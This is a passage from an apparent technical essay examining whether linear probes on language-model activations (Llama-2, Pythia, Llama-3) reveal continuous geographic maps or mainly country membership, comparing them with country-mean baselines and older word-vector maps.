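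This case is invented, but there is some evidence that occasional large errors matter. In Barenholtz's random splits, Llama-2-7B had an R² of 0.89 for latitude and a median error of 3 degrees. If the standard deviation of latitude across the dataset is about 25 degrees (a guess, but it can't be far off), an R² of 0.89 means a root-mean-square error of about 8 degrees. Normally distributed errors of that size would have a median between 5 and 6 degrees. A median of 3 suggests that most predictions are better than the R² implies and a minority are much worse. Barenholtz also found higher within-country correlations after removing country from the activations and refitting the probe, as one would expect if errors about country had been masking local information.

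The replacement test shows that Llama-2's map would improve if someone supplied the right countries and erased the detail within each country. That detail may still be useful for places whose country Llama-2 gets right.

### A baseline that knows the answer

The baseline has the same advantage in the main comparison. It starts with each place's country, which Llama-2 has to work out from a name that is often ambiguous or obscure. The baseline scores 0.96 partly because it never puts a place in the wrong country.

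If a predictor that knows only countries recognises the country for a share q of places and guesses the world average for the rest, its R² is q times η². For latitude, q = 0.92 gives an R² of 0.88, enough to match Llama-2. If the predictor instead names a random wrong country when it fails, each mistake lowers R² by twice as much, and it has to be right 96% of the time. Real mistakes would often lower R² by less than either kind, since mistaking a Belgian town for a French one moves it only a few degrees. Good but imperfect country knowledge is therefore enough to explain Llama-2's overall score, but these calculations cannot show that Llama-2 has no other geographic knowledge.

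Llama-2 does worse on places that are probably less familiar. Barenholtz divided the test places by whether they have their own entry in Wikipedia2Vec, a set of vectors for individual Wikipedia articles. Llama-2-7B scored 0.89 for latitude and 0.90 for longitude on the 5,995 places with an entry, but only 0.70 and 0.71 on the 695 without one. The country-mean baseline doesn't use place names, so obscure names don't affect it.

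A fairer baseline would have to identify the country from the same activations. One could train a classifier to do this and then answer with that country's centroid. *OpenStreetView-5M* (Astruc, Dufour and colleagues, 2024) made a similar comparison for street-level photographs, training different small networks to locate photographs from the output of a fixed image-recognition network. One that predicted coordinates directly had a mean error of 2,992 km. One that only chose among 222 countries did about as well, with a mean error of 2,981 km, even though it chose the right country for only 56% of the photographs.

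A classifier that chose among 2,800 regions picked the right one 30% of the time, but its mean error was 2,858 km, only 4% lower than when choosing among 222 countries. Mean distance therefore reflects local knowledge only weakly when many errors are large. Astruc and colleagues point out that a few very poor predictions can spoil the average of an otherwise good method.

Barenholtz compared the baseline with models no larger than Llama-2-7B and recommends testing it against larger ones. More recent models can still name countries much more reliably than cities. *GPSBench* (2026) tested 14 models on matching coordinates to places, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was 96.5% accurate for countries, 72.9% for provinces and 23.0% for cities. Its accuracy for provinces shows that it knows more than countries. However, these scores measure only the model's answers, and a probe on its activations might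 recover more or less than it states.

### What the probe is fitted to do

The probe's weights were fitted to reduce total squared error, not to put cities in order, and nearly all of the variance the probe can explain lies between countries. Suppose a change in the weights reduces the squared error in placing countries by 1% of the total variance in latitude, but adds scatter within countries equal to a fifth of the true within-country variance. Within-country variance is 4% of the total, so the scatter adds 0.2 × 0.04, or 0.8%, to the error, and the fit still improves. The choice of layer has the same bias. Barenholtz picked the layer with the best R², but another layer might order cities better while placing countries slightly worse.

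The correlations of 0.35 and 0.23 therefore come from a probe trained to map the whole world, and the activations may contain more local information than it recovers. A probe trained only to predict each place's distance north and east of its country's centroid might recover more, because its training would not sacrifice local order to place countries more accurately.

### One correlation for 273 countries

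Each within-country correlation in the table is a single number computed from all the test places. Robinson describes this kind of correlation as an average of the correlations inside each group, weighted by group size. Because countries also differ in spread, each country's weight is the number of its places times the spread of their true coordinates times the spread of their predicted coordinates.

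Countries differ greatly in weight. If the predictions spread in proportion to the places themselves, a country with 1,000 test places and a spread of 8 degrees has 320 times the weight of one with 50 test places and a spread of 2 degrees. A country with only one test place has no weight, because that place's deviation from the country mean is zero.

The sample leans towards English-speaking countries, so the United States probably has many of the places. Because it is also wide, it must strongly affect the correlation for longitude, as must Russia, Canada and Australia. The pooled figures could therefore understate or overstate how well Llama-2 orders places within countries. Llama-2 might order the towns of Portugal or Japan very well with little effect on the pooled figures. But names such as "Iowa's Dallas County" include the state, so part of the correlation may come from reading state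 names, with little local order anywhere else.

Results for individual countries would settle this, but Barenholtz gives only the pooled correlations and the errors for each continent when it is left out of training. Godey and colleagues grouped their probes' squared errors by country, then summarised them with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when every country has the same error and approaches 1 when a few countries have nearly all of it. The coefficient does not measure order. The errors for each country would also be hard to interpret, because they combine the misplacement of the whole country with mistakes inside it. A small country would tend to have small errors even under a centroid predictor, because none of its towns is far from the middle. Barenholtz has published the code, derived data and result files, so somebody could calculate correlations for the larger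 countries fairly easily.

### The Llama-3 globe

One reproduction of the world map happens to remove many of the mistakes about country. *There is a globe in your LLM* (jacob_drori, 2024), a short LessWrong post, used Gurnee and Tegmark's places with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a later Meta model trained to follow instructions. The probe predicted three coordinates for each place, as a point on a globe, instead of latitude and longitude. This removes the artificial break in longitude at 180 degrees, but the probe could still be using country labels, since it can add up three coordinates for each country as easily as two.

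Before fitting the probe, jacob_drori asked the model which country each of the 40,000 places was in and dropped the 7,000 or so it got wrong. The activations came from the last token of each name, 70% of the way through the model. On a held-out fifth of the places, the average straight-line distance through the Earth between the true and predicted points was 535 miles (about 860 km), roughly the distance from Paris to Berlin.

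The filter should make the map look better in two ways. It removes many of the places that a probe would put on the wrong continent, and these weigh heavily in a mean. If one place in fifty missed by 4,000 miles, those places alone would add 80 miles to the average. It also favours famous places, whose position within the country the model is more likely to know. At the same time, it makes a comparison with country averages much fairer, because the model can now name the country of every place on the map. (The match isn't perfect, since a model can answer a question about a country without the activation on the place's name having already made the country easy to read.)

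jacob_drori did not calculate what country averages would score on this measure, but a rough estimate is possible. If a country is a disc of area A with places spread evenly over it, their average distance from its centre is

(2/3) × √(A/π)

This gives about 170 miles for France, 420 for India and 660 for the contiguous United States. Even if half the places were in countries as big as the United States and the other half in countries the size of France, a centroid predictor would miss by about 415 miles on average. The formula treats countries as discs, so it underestimates the error for long ones such as Chile, but a predictor with no local knowledge could plausibly match or beat the Llama-3 globe.

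A probe that captures local positions well could also miss by an average of 535 miles if it put some countries in the wrong place, so the mean distance can't distinguish between the two. The within-country correlation could, and it would be better to measure it on the filtered places than on the full set, because fewer mistakes about country would obscure the local order.

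## What position information remains once country is removed

Barenholtz also subtracted country from the activations and fitted a new probe to what was left. The new probe cannot locate countries, but it orders the places within them considerably better than the whole-world probe did.

### Subtracting each country's average activation

The subtraction starts from a one-hot code, which is a row of numbers for each place, with a 1 in the column for its true country and a 0 in every other column. Barenholtz fitted a ridge regression that predicts the activation from this code, using only the training places, and subtracted its predictions from the activations of all the places. The code is the same for every French town, so the regression predicts the same activation for all of them. Apart from a little shrinkage caused by the penalty, that prediction is the average over the French training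 places. For a place x in country c, what remains is

R(x) = a(x) − m(c)

where m(c) is the country's average activation. If country labels were the only geographic information in the activations, a probe fitted to R(x) should fail both at locating countries and at ordering the places within them.

The subtraction removed between a fifth and a quarter of the variance in the activations. The table shows how new probes, fitted after the subtraction, performed on the test places, with latitude first in each pair. The last two rows are from another experiment, which used word vectors.

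| | Llama-2-7B, R² | Llama-2-7B, correlation within countries | Pythia-2.8B, R² | Pythia-2.8B, correlation within countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full activations | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.20 / 0.12 |
| Country removed | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.55 / 0.53 | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.47 / 0.49 |
| Country and word-vector structure removed | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.46 / 0.39 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.37 / 0.34 |
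| Country and random directions removed | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.54 / 0.52 | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.46 / 0.49 |

The R² of 0.01 and the correlation of 0.55 describe the same predictions, but the R² is measured across the whole world and the correlation within countries. Squaring 0.55 gives 0.30, so the new probe can account for about 30% of the variance in latitude within countries. That variance is only 4% of the total, and 30% of 4% is 1.2%. For longitude, the figure is 28% of 3%, or 0.8%. A probe that captures only position within a country could hardly score higher than this on a world map.

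Some position information remains within countries, but it is coarse. If true and predicted positions are roughly normally distributed with correlation r, the predictions put a fraction 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π of pairs in the right order. For two places in the same country, a correlation of 0.35 gets the north-south order right 61% of the time and a correlation of 0.55 gets it right 69% of the time, against 50% for guessing. If latitudes within countries have a standard deviation of 5 degrees, guessing the latitude of the country's centroid gives a typical error of 5 degrees. Adding the probe's local information with the best weighting would reduce that error to about 4.2 degrees at a correlation of 0.55.

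### Why the new probe orders places better

Subtracting a country's average cannot add information about local position. It removes the same list of numbers from every place in the country, so any set of weights orders those places the same way before and after. The weights that reach 0.55 would therefore also reach 0.55 on the original activations, which already contained the local information. The whole improvement comes from fitting different weights.

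The weights differ because the subtraction changes what the probe is fitted to do. Within each country, the training places' remaining activations add up to zero (again apart from the shrinkage). True coordinates enter the ridge solution only through the product RᵀY, and anything that is constant within a country cancels out of it:

RᵀY = Rᵀ(Y − country means)

Barenholtz fitted the new probe to ordinary latitudes and longitudes. For a given penalty, however, its weights are almost the same as if it had been fitted to each place's distance north and east of its country's centroid, so it is in effect a probe trained only on local position.

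Barenholtz does not say why such a probe does so much better, so this explanation is an inference. A probe for the whole world needs large weights on whatever distinguishes countries, and these weights magnify small confusions. For example, there is a Saint-Louis in Alsace and another in Senegal. Suppose the activation for the Alsatian town is nine parts France and one part Senegal. With France's centroid near 47° north and Senegal's near 14°, a world probe puts the town 3.3 degrees too far south, which is a large error within France. A probe for local position would probably put little weight on the difference between France and Senegal, because a trace of Senegal rarely indicates where in France a town is. It would place Saint-Louis near the middle of France, and its larger weights would be on more informative features.

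Confusions of this kind would help to explain why Llama-2's map improved when Barenholtz replaced each prediction with its country's average.

The method also does not automatically produce such a rise. Barenholtz applied the same procedure to the death years of historical figures, removing the century in which each person died. The correlation within centuries barely changed, going from 0.12 to 0.13 in Llama-2-7B and from 0.10 to 0.09 in Pythia-2.8B.

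The correlations for places may be slightly low because of how the ridge penalty was chosen. Barenholtz chose it by its error on the full coordinates. The new probe can explain only about 1% of their variance, so selecting on that error tends to produce a heavy penalty. A penalty chosen for order within countries might give higher correlations.

### How much of the remainder word vectors share

Some local order could come from the words in a place's name, without knowledge of the place itself. For instance, American towns with Spanish names are more common in the south-west, so a network could use the word "Santa" to guess a town's location without recognising the town. To estimate this share, Barenholtz used static word vectors, averaged over the words in each name. On their own, these averages barely order places within countries.

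Barenholtz first removed country from the word vectors in the same way as from the activations, then used a second regression to predict what was left of the activations from what was left of the word vectors. Those predictions were subtracted too. Removing this much variance could worsen a probe's predictions whatever was removed, so Barenholtz ran a control that removed random directions holding the same share of the variance.

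The random removal, used as a control, had almost no effect, but removing the word-vector structure lowered Llama-2-7B's correlations to 0.46 for latitude and 0.39 for longitude. The variance explained within countries fell from 29% after the random removal to 21% for latitude, and from 27% to 15% for longitude. The drops in Pythia-2.8B were similar. When Barenholtz resampled the test countries 1,000 times, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero for both coordinates in both models.

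Roughly a quarter to a half of the remaining local signal overlaps with what averaged word vectors contain. The rest could be knowledge of individual places, or it could come from word associations that these vectors can't capture, since each word has only one vector and averaging discards word order.

The way Barenholtz split the names makes what remains even harder to interpret. The splitting rule keeps apostrophes inside words, so "Iowa's" in "Iowa's Dallas County" is a single word. GloVe probably has no vector for it, because the possessive ending is a separate word in GloVe's training text. If so, the name's vector is the average of the vectors for "Dallas", which suggests Texas, and "County". Subtracting the word-vector structure would then leave most of the contribution from the word "Iowa".

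### Continuous position or smaller regions

State words appear in about a quarter of the names in Gurnee and Tegmark's dataset and could supply a large part of the local order. Suppose that the places with these names account for a quarter of the variance within countries, that a probe can read each one's state from the activations, and that the state's centroid accounts for 95% of the variance in their position (a guess, but a reasonable one for a country as wide as the United States). Suppose also that the activations contain no local information about any other place. The probe could then explain 0.25 × 0.95, or 24%, of the variance within countries. That gives a correlation of 0.49, which is within the observed range of 0.47 to 0.55.

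This would help to explain why Pythia-2.8B nearly matches Llama-2-7B once country is removed, although it is much worse at placing countries. Carrying the word "Iowa" forward to the end of a name takes far less geographic knowledge than recalling where an unlabelled town is. The calculation shows only that state words could be enough. Some of the labelled places are probably in small provinces of small countries, where they contribute little variance, and the models may know the state of many places whose names don't mention it.

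Even without state words, a correlation of 0.55 requires very little detail. If places are spread evenly from south to north, knowing only whether a place is in the northern or southern half of the country, for just 40% of them, explains 30% of the variance in latitude, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.55.

Position information could also remain without any features for regions smaller than countries. Subtracting a country's average activation leaves the variation around that average, including any partial resemblance to neighbouring countries. If the activation for El Paso contains a trace of the feature for Mexico, and the activation for Detroit a trace of the feature for Canada, a probe can put El Paso south of Detroit. Such traces could vary smoothly with distance from the border, which would make position continuous even though every feature stands for a country. Gurnee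 and Tegmark had this sort of mixture in mind when they conjectured a mesh of reference points.

Tests of what models write do not show whether models represent places by nested categories or by continuous position. In *Are Large Language Models Geospatially Knowledgeable?* (2023), adding "NY" after "Albany" in a prompt led a model to generate other cities that were almost always closer to the right Albany. The state abbreviation helps the model identify the place, but it could do so by selecting either a category or a position. *GPSBench* found that when models failed to match coordinates to the right city, they still named the right country in 80% of cases. Either nested categories or a continuous map with errors of one or two hundred kilometres would produce this pattern.

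*Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) used spatial autocorrelation, which measures whether nearby places have similar values, and found that features obtained for place names had spatial patterns related to location. But a feature that is on in Bavaria and off elsewhere would also score highly, so a high score alone does not show whether a feature encodes continuous position or membership in a region.

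### Evidence for features the size of a state

The closest anyone has come to testing states directly is Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*. An ordinary probe has fixed targets, latitude and longitude. Modell's probe chooses its own targets by searching for the functions of position, f, that a weighted sum of the activations can predict best. It makes this quantity small by adjusting f and the weights w together:

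Σ (f(z) − w·a − b)² + a penalty on large weights + a penalty on sharp bends in f

Here z is a place's position, a is its activation and b is a constant. Each f must have a variance of 1, which rules out the trivial solution where f is zero everywhere, and must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

Modell applied this method to 17,381 places in the contiguous United States, using activations from layer 16 of Llama-2-7B. If the activations represented position only as two straight scales, the predictable functions would be latitude, longitude and weighted sums of the two. Modell found many more, and the most predictable was easier to predict than either latitude or longitude. Modell then rotated the functions to make each one close to zero over most of the map. Many of the top 32 were concentrated on particular states, and Modell concluded that the activations approximately separate these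 states.

State categories would produce this result, but a smooth map that bends through many dimensions might too. If 32 functions have to divide up the country and each is confined to one patch, the patches will be roughly the size of states either way. The edges of the patches would be better evidence, since categories should change abruptly at a state border. But the penalty on sharp bends discourages abrupt changes, and Modell did not remove states from the activations to see what was left.

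Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) name the two possibilities in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. A presence-coding feature records whether a discrete property holds, such as whether a token is the word "cat". A value-coding feature records a quantity, such as a coordinate. To show the second kind, they trained a small network on pairs of the 1,000 most populous US cities to predict which quadrant one city lies in relative to the other (Seattle is north-west of Denver). The network saw no text or coordinates, but a probe on its representations of the cities predicted the coordinates of cities left out of the probe's training with an R² of 0.98.

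A further experiment tested whether the network relied on those coordinates. Erasing everything in each city's representation except the directions that encode them lowered the network's accuracy from 97.9% to 93.2%. Erasing only those directions lowered it to 22.4%, about what guessing among four quadrants would give. This network clearly uses continuous position, because comparing coordinates is the easiest way to do its task.

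Language models are harder to classify. Prieto and colleagues define a value-coding feature as a quantity that a weighted sum can recover, but a probe built from country or state labels can also recover latitude quite well. Their other criterion is whether the arrangement of features reflects how often they occur together in the data. No two cities were correlated in their network's training data, so co-occurrence could not have produced the map, but in ordinary text nearby places and the names of their states often occur together. Prieto and colleagues leave separating the two kinds of feature in realistic cases to future work.

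### Removing states and provinces as well

A direct test, which nobody appears to have published, would extend Barenholtz's procedure from countries to states or provinces. One could use each place's true coordinates to identify its state, subtract that state's average activation, and fit a new probe. One would then subtract state averages from the true and predicted positions and measure the correlation between them. If the activations contain only countries and states, this correlation should be near zero. The word "Iowa" couldn't raise it, since it is the same for every place in Iowa.

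A related experiment suggests that testing for position within a country is practical. *Revealing economic facts* (Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill, 2025) used a linear model on Llama-3-8B's activations to predict economic statistics such as unemployment for 3,142 US counties. Each state's counties were either all in the training data or all in the test data. Within individual states that had at least 50 counties, the linear model ranked counties better than the language model's written answers did, for most statistics and in most states. The experiment didn't test whether the activations also order a state's counties from west to east, but the same design could.

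The expected correlation is low even if the model has a continuous map. Suppose a probe's estimate of local position is the true position plus an error that is equally large in small regions and big ones. A within-country correlation of 0.55 implies that the error's variance is 2.3 times the true variance within countries. If places are spread a quarter as widely within a state as within a country, the true variance shrinks to a sixteenth and the error does not shrink at all. The correlation becomes

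√(0.0625 / (0.0625 + 2.3)) ≈ 0.16

A continuous map of this precision would therefore give a result of 0.16. Several thousand test places should be enough to distinguish that from zero, as long as there aren't too few in each state.

A clearly positive result would rule out a hierarchy that stops at states, but the model could still have features for counties or metropolitan areas. One could repeat the subtraction at each finer level, but there would soon be too few places in each area.

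Comparing towns across a state border avoids this problem. Omaha, Nebraska, and Council Bluffs, Iowa, face each other across the Missouri River, and Des Moines, Iowa, is about 200 km further east. With the state words left out of the names, a probe that relies on state categories should place Council Bluffs closer to Des Moines than to Omaha, whereas a continuous map should put it beside Omaha. One such trio is not enough evidence, because text about Council Bluffs constantly mentions Omaha. A few hundred pairs of towns, all the same distance apart and half of the pairs split by a state border, would show whether the predicted positions jump at the border.

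## Maps from word vectors, from 2009 to 2026

Researchers were drawing maps of cities from word counts long before anyone probed Llama-2. In this older work, a program counts which words appear near each other in a large body of text, compresses the counts into one fixed list of numbers per word, and compares the lists, without running the names through a neural network. The names of nearby places tend to appear near the same words, so their lists are similar. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives this link from regularities in how often words occur together. If word counts alone can produce a map about as detailed as a language model's, the model's map is poor evidence that the model contains anything more than word statistics.

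### Fifty American cities in three newspapers

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, studied 50 of the largest US cities using samples of 3 to 5 million words from each of three mid-1990s newspapers. They used latent semantic analysis, which starts from a table with a row for each word and a column for each paragraph. Each entry depends on how often the word occurs in the paragraph, and words that occur evenly throughout the text get less weight. For the *New York Times*, the table had 53,263 rows and 35,299 columns. A matrix factorisation then compresses each row to 300 numbers. Two city names get similar numbers if they appear in paragraphs with similar vocabulary, even if they never appear together.

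The similarity of two cities with lists a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Louwerse and Zwaan calculated this for every pair of cities and turned the results into a map with multidimensional scaling, which arranges points on a flat sheet so that more similar cities lie closer together. They used the true coordinates only to check the result, whereas a probe needs them to set its weights. However, the scaling can't determine which end of the map is north, because a mirror image fits the similarities equally well.

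These are the correlations between the maps and the true positions. The last column compares both coordinates at once.

| Newspaper | Longitude | Latitude | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| *New York Times* | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| *Los Angeles Times* | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

All 50 cities are in the United States, so country membership cannot explain any of these correlations. Even a few million words of newspaper text contain some information about where cities are within the country.

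However, the correlations are low enough that very coarse regions could explain them. Louwerse and Zwaan list each city's coordinates and its census region (West, Midwest, Northeast or South). One can calculate from that list that assigning every city the average position of its region would give correlations of 0.86 with true longitude and 0.61 with true latitude, well above the best results from the newspapers. A representation that sorted the cities into four regions with a fair number of mistakes could therefore match the newspaper maps.

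States could also be responsible, as Louwerse and Zwaan recognised. Newspaper stories often open with a city and its state, so Memphis and Nashville might be similar only because "Tennessee" follows both. To check this, they counted how often the city names appeared within four or five words of one another in a trillion words of web text. These counts don't directly involve state names, yet the map still correlated with longitude at 0.36 and latitude at 0.32, so shared state names are not the whole explanation. But 15 of the 50 cities are in California or Texas, and writers often list cities in the same state together, so the counts could still reflect states more than distances.

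People make mistakes that suggest they rely on states too. Louwerse and Zwaan describe an experiment in which people wrongly judged San Diego, California, to be further west than Reno, Nevada. Reno is further west, although most of Nevada lies east of California. Pairs like this would make a good test for word vectors, because state categories and true positions predict opposite answers.

A later study found a way to tell north from south without fitting anything to coordinates. Gatti, Marelli and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations*, took word vectors for 25 European capitals in eight languages and scored each city k by

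linguistic latitude = cos(k, "North") − cos(k, "South")

They used "East" and "West" in the same way for longitude. True latitude accounted for 24% of the variance in the latitude score, and true longitude for 10% of the variance in the longitude score. Every capital is in a different country, so the test cannot distinguish a city's position from its country's.

In a second experiment, Gatti and colleagues asked Italian students which of two Italian cities was further north. The students answered faster when the cities' linguistic latitudes were further apart. This shows a connection between text and human judgement within one country, but it does not show that the vectors put Italian cities in the right order, because the analysis used only the size of the gap and ignored its direction.

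### Fitting word vectors to the globe

Konkol, Brychcín and colleagues (2017), in *Geographical Evaluation of Word Embeddings*, came much closer to the later probing experiments. They fitted a linear map from word vectors to points on a globe, with a penalty on large weights, using 124 cities spread evenly over the world. They tested it on 316 others. Random placement would give an average error of 10,007 km. The average error was 1,437 km for the best vectors, which came from latent semantic analysis of Wikipedia, and 2,604 km for 300-dimensional GloVe vectors.

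Average distance error can hide local structure, since a map that shifts every city the same way has large errors but keeps neighbours together. Konkol and colleagues therefore also measured the fraction of each city's ten nearest neighbours on the real globe that were also among its ten nearest on the predicted globe. Random vectors scored 0.03, GloVe 0.22 and latent semantic analysis 0.42. Vectors that did well on average distance usually did well on neighbours too.

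But "local" covers a large area here. There are only 316 test cities worldwide, so a city and its ten nearest neighbours make up about 3% of them and cover, on average, about 3% of the inhabited land. That is over 4 million square kilometres, nearly half the area of the United States. Many of the ten neighbours will be in other countries, so a predictor given only the locations of countries could score well.

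The published error map doesn't show whether predicted cities cluster by country, and Konkol and colleagues do not report any such clustering. Lines on the map connect the true positions of 22 cities, such as Bogota, Prague and Yangon, to the positions predicted from several kinds of vectors. Nearly all the cities are in different countries, so hardly any pairs could cluster by country.

For most of the vectors, the error was at most 2,500 km for about 90% of cities and much larger for the rest. Konkol and colleagues found no clear relation between a city's error and how often Wikipedia mentions it. They checked the worst cases by hand and found that the main problem was names that usually refer to something else. Text about Kobe Bryant affects the vector for Kobe, and text about Otto von Bismarck affects the one for Bismarck, North Dakota. A static vector combines all the uses of a name,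 so a city's estimated position can be wrong even if the text about the city contains plenty of geographical clues.

### Predicting shared borders

*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) compared static vectors from Word2Vec with several early language models, including GPT-2 and two sizes of BERT, on 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 people. With a linear probe, the large version of BERT had an average error of 3,077 km, Word2Vec 3,447 km and GPT-2 4,498 km. With a small neural network as the probe, Word2Vec had the lowest average error, 2,612 km. Probes trained on shuffled coordinates missed by about 7,000 to 8,000 km. The paper described the predictions as fairly accurate at the level of continents but imprecise.

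They also trained a classifier to predict whether two countries share a border from the representations of their names. Its accuracy was 85% for Word2Vec and between 81% and 87% for the language models, against about 50% when they shuffled the answers. Isolated country labels would carry no information about borders, so this looks like evidence that the representations contain the layout of countries.

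However, knowing only which continent each country is on might be enough to do well on this test. Countries that share a border are nearly always on the same continent, while only about a fifth of random pairs are. If the test contained equal numbers of neighbours and random other pairs, as the 50% control suggests, answering "yes" for every pair on the same continent would be right 85% to 90% of the time. A harder test would use only pairs from the same continent, such as France and Spain, which share a border, and France and Portugal, which do not.

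The similarities between cities are more direct evidence of country clustering. In Word2Vec, two cities in the same country had an average cosine similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.24 for two cities in different countries. The gap was much smaller in the language models, between 0.01 and 0.12, partly because all their city representations were very similar to one another. Cities in the same country are also closer together on average, so separating the effect of country from that of distance would require comparing pairs that are the same distance apart.

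Liétard and colleagues concluded that the language models did not encode much more geographic information than Word2Vec, but that larger versions of the same model encoded more than smaller ones. Barenholtz notes that Gurnee and Tegmark criticised this work as limited to a few hundred cities and small models. The study used thousands of cities, but the criticism about model size is fair. Its largest models were many times smaller than any Llama-2 model, so the comparison gave little evidence about larger models.

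### Word vectors on the Llama-2 places

Barenholtz made the comparison at a larger scale, using Gurnee and Tegmark's places. A probe on GloVe vectors, averaged over the words in each name, reached an R² of 0.47 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. A probe on averaged vectors from fastText, another set of word vectors, reached 0.59 for both.

Barenholtz treats these scores as a lower bound on what word associations can support, because averaging is a crude way to represent a name. The cities called Hamilton in Ontario and New Zealand share the same average, which also includes mentions of people called Hamilton. A language model might score higher only because it better identifies which place a name refers to.

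Barenholtz used entity vectors from Wikipedia2Vec to separate these problems from the associations themselves. Each Wikipedia article has its own vector, so the two Hamiltons have different ones. Training adjusts an article's vector to predict the words around links to that article and the other articles it is linked with. The vectors are still static, with 300 numbers each, and no network processes a name. Wikipedia2Vec has vectors for 89% of the places.

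The table shows R² and within-country correlations, with latitude first in each pair. The R² values all come from places that have an entity vector, so that they are comparable. The correlations for the entity vectors also come from those places, but the other correlations come from the fuller set.

| | R² | Correlation within countries |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | about 0.05 |
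| Wikipedia2Vec entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.20 / 0.12 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.35 / 0.23 |

The entity vectors match Pythia-2.8B on both measures. Fixed associations attached to the right place are therefore enough to produce Pythia's map, including the little order it shows within countries. Llama-2-7B does better than both. GloVe has almost no order within countries. By the earlier formula for pairs, a correlation of 0.05 means that about 52% of pairs are in the right order, and the entity vectors' correlation of 0.25 for latitude means that 58% are.

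Barenholtz acknowledges two advantages of the entity vectors. Each vector is already matched to the correct place, whereas a language model has to infer the place from its name, and the vectors are trained on Wikipedia, which is also the source of the dataset. Training on links probably helps too. An article about a French town usually links to its department, its region and France, so this training directly associates the town with those nested regions. That association could produce the correlation of 0.25 without any continuous representation of position.

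The entity vectors may also contain more local order than these figures show. Pythia's correlations more than doubled after Barenholtz removed country and fitted a new probe. Barenholtz reports this step only for the two language models, so although the entity vectors match Pythia on the whole-world probe, they may not match it once country is removed. Subtracting country from the entity vectors and fitting a new probe would be a simple way to find out.

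### Similar R², very different typical errors

The entity vectors and Pythia-2.8B have about the same R², but their median errors are 2,448 km and 1,192 km, respectively. Llama-2-7B has a moderately higher R² and a median error of 758 km. Median errors can differ this much at similar R² because R² depends on squared errors, which give great weight to the worst predictions, while the median doesn't depend on how large the worst errors are.

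Suppose one map misses each of ten places by 2,400 km. A second map misses nine of them by 800 km and the tenth by 7,200 km. The sums of squared errors are identical:

10 × 2,400² = 9 × 800² + 7,200² = 57.6 million

The two maps would have about the same R², but the median error is 2,400 km on the first and 800 km on the second.

The entity vectors seem to resemble the first map, and the language models the second. If the places have standard deviations of about 25 degrees in latitude and 80 degrees in longitude (both guesses), normally distributed errors at an R² of 0.79 would have a median of about 2,600 km, close to the entity vectors' 2,448 km. For Pythia and Llama-2-7B, the same calculation gives more than twice the actual medians, so a minority of very large errors must be lowering their R², as was already apparent in Llama-2-7B's latitudes.

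Confusion between places that share a name probably explains much of the difference. The entity vectors avoid this confusion, but their median error is much larger. It is 2,448 km, about the distance from Paris to Moscow, so they must often put a place nearer to some other country than to its own. Their R² is still 0.79, close to the earlier estimate for a predictor based only on continents.

The language models' advantage is therefore much clearer in the median errors than in R². It could come entirely from better knowledge of which country each place is in, because a predictor that put every place at its country's centroid would have errors well below 758 km for most countries.

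### Removing the directions of country names

Barenholtz tried to measure the contribution of countries by removing the country names from GloVe word vectors. Barenholtz took the vectors for 68 country names, found up to 20 directions that account for most of the variation among them, removed those directions from the averaged vector of every place, and fitted a new probe. As a control, Barenholtz did the same with 200 sets of random words, matched to the country names in number, frequency, capitalisation and vector length.

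Removing the country-name directions lowered the R² for latitude by 0.095, compared with an average of 0.032 for the random words, and the R² for longitude by 0.091, compared with 0.055. Removing the names of regions and continents lowered the R² for latitude by 0.053, compared with 0.022 for random words. Words about climate had a small effect, with a drop of 0.019 compared with 0.008. Words about language and culture, economic terms and words for compass directions had no more effect than random words.

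The probe uses the country-name directions more than comparable ones, but it keeps about four-fifths of its R² for latitude without them. More than a fifth of the latitude signal may still be about countries, because the procedure removes the directions that distinguish the words "France" and "Japan", which may not be the ones that distinguish French places from Japanese ones. The vector for "France" reflects text about diplomacy and football teams, while the vectors for words in French place names reflect other French words, neighbouring towns and French surnames, all of which indicate the country without naming it.

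The reason is easy to see in symbols. Let P be the operation that picks out the part of a vector lying in the removed directions, and let m(c) be the average vector of the places in country c. After the removal, that average becomes

m(c) − P m(c)

The new probe can still tell two countries apart if these reduced averages differ, and they almost certainly do, because 280 of the 300 dimensions remain. Also, the 68 names cover only a quarter of the 273 country labels in the dataset, and 20 directions cannot capture all the differences even among those 68.

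Subtracting country averages from Llama-2's activations removed all of m(c), in every direction, so the probe had almost no R² left. The two results are compatible because country membership can account for nearly all of a probe's score even though the directions of country names account for only a small part of it.

### Country names in the input

Country can also enter a map much more directly, if researchers write the country's name next to the city's. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) tested commercial embedding models, which are neural networks that turn a whole piece of text into one list of numbers. They picked a few pairs of places at opposite ends of a scale, added up the differences between each pair's vectors to get an axis d, and scored every other place by its cosine similarity to d, without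 fitting a probe.

Feuerstein and colleagues tested whether such a model treats longitude as a circle. They took well-known populated places from Gurnee and Tegmark's dataset and divided the globe into three stretches. Their scores correlated with the places' east-west order at 0.79 from Manhattan to Budapest, 0.70 from Budapest to Tokyo and 0.93 from Tokyo across the Pacific to Manhattan. They suggest that the last result may reflect a circular representation, because that stretch crosses the break in longitude at 180 degrees.

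However, the text they gave the model for each place included its country, as in "Manhattan, United States". If the model simply averaged word vectors, the result would be

(Manhattan + United + States) / 3

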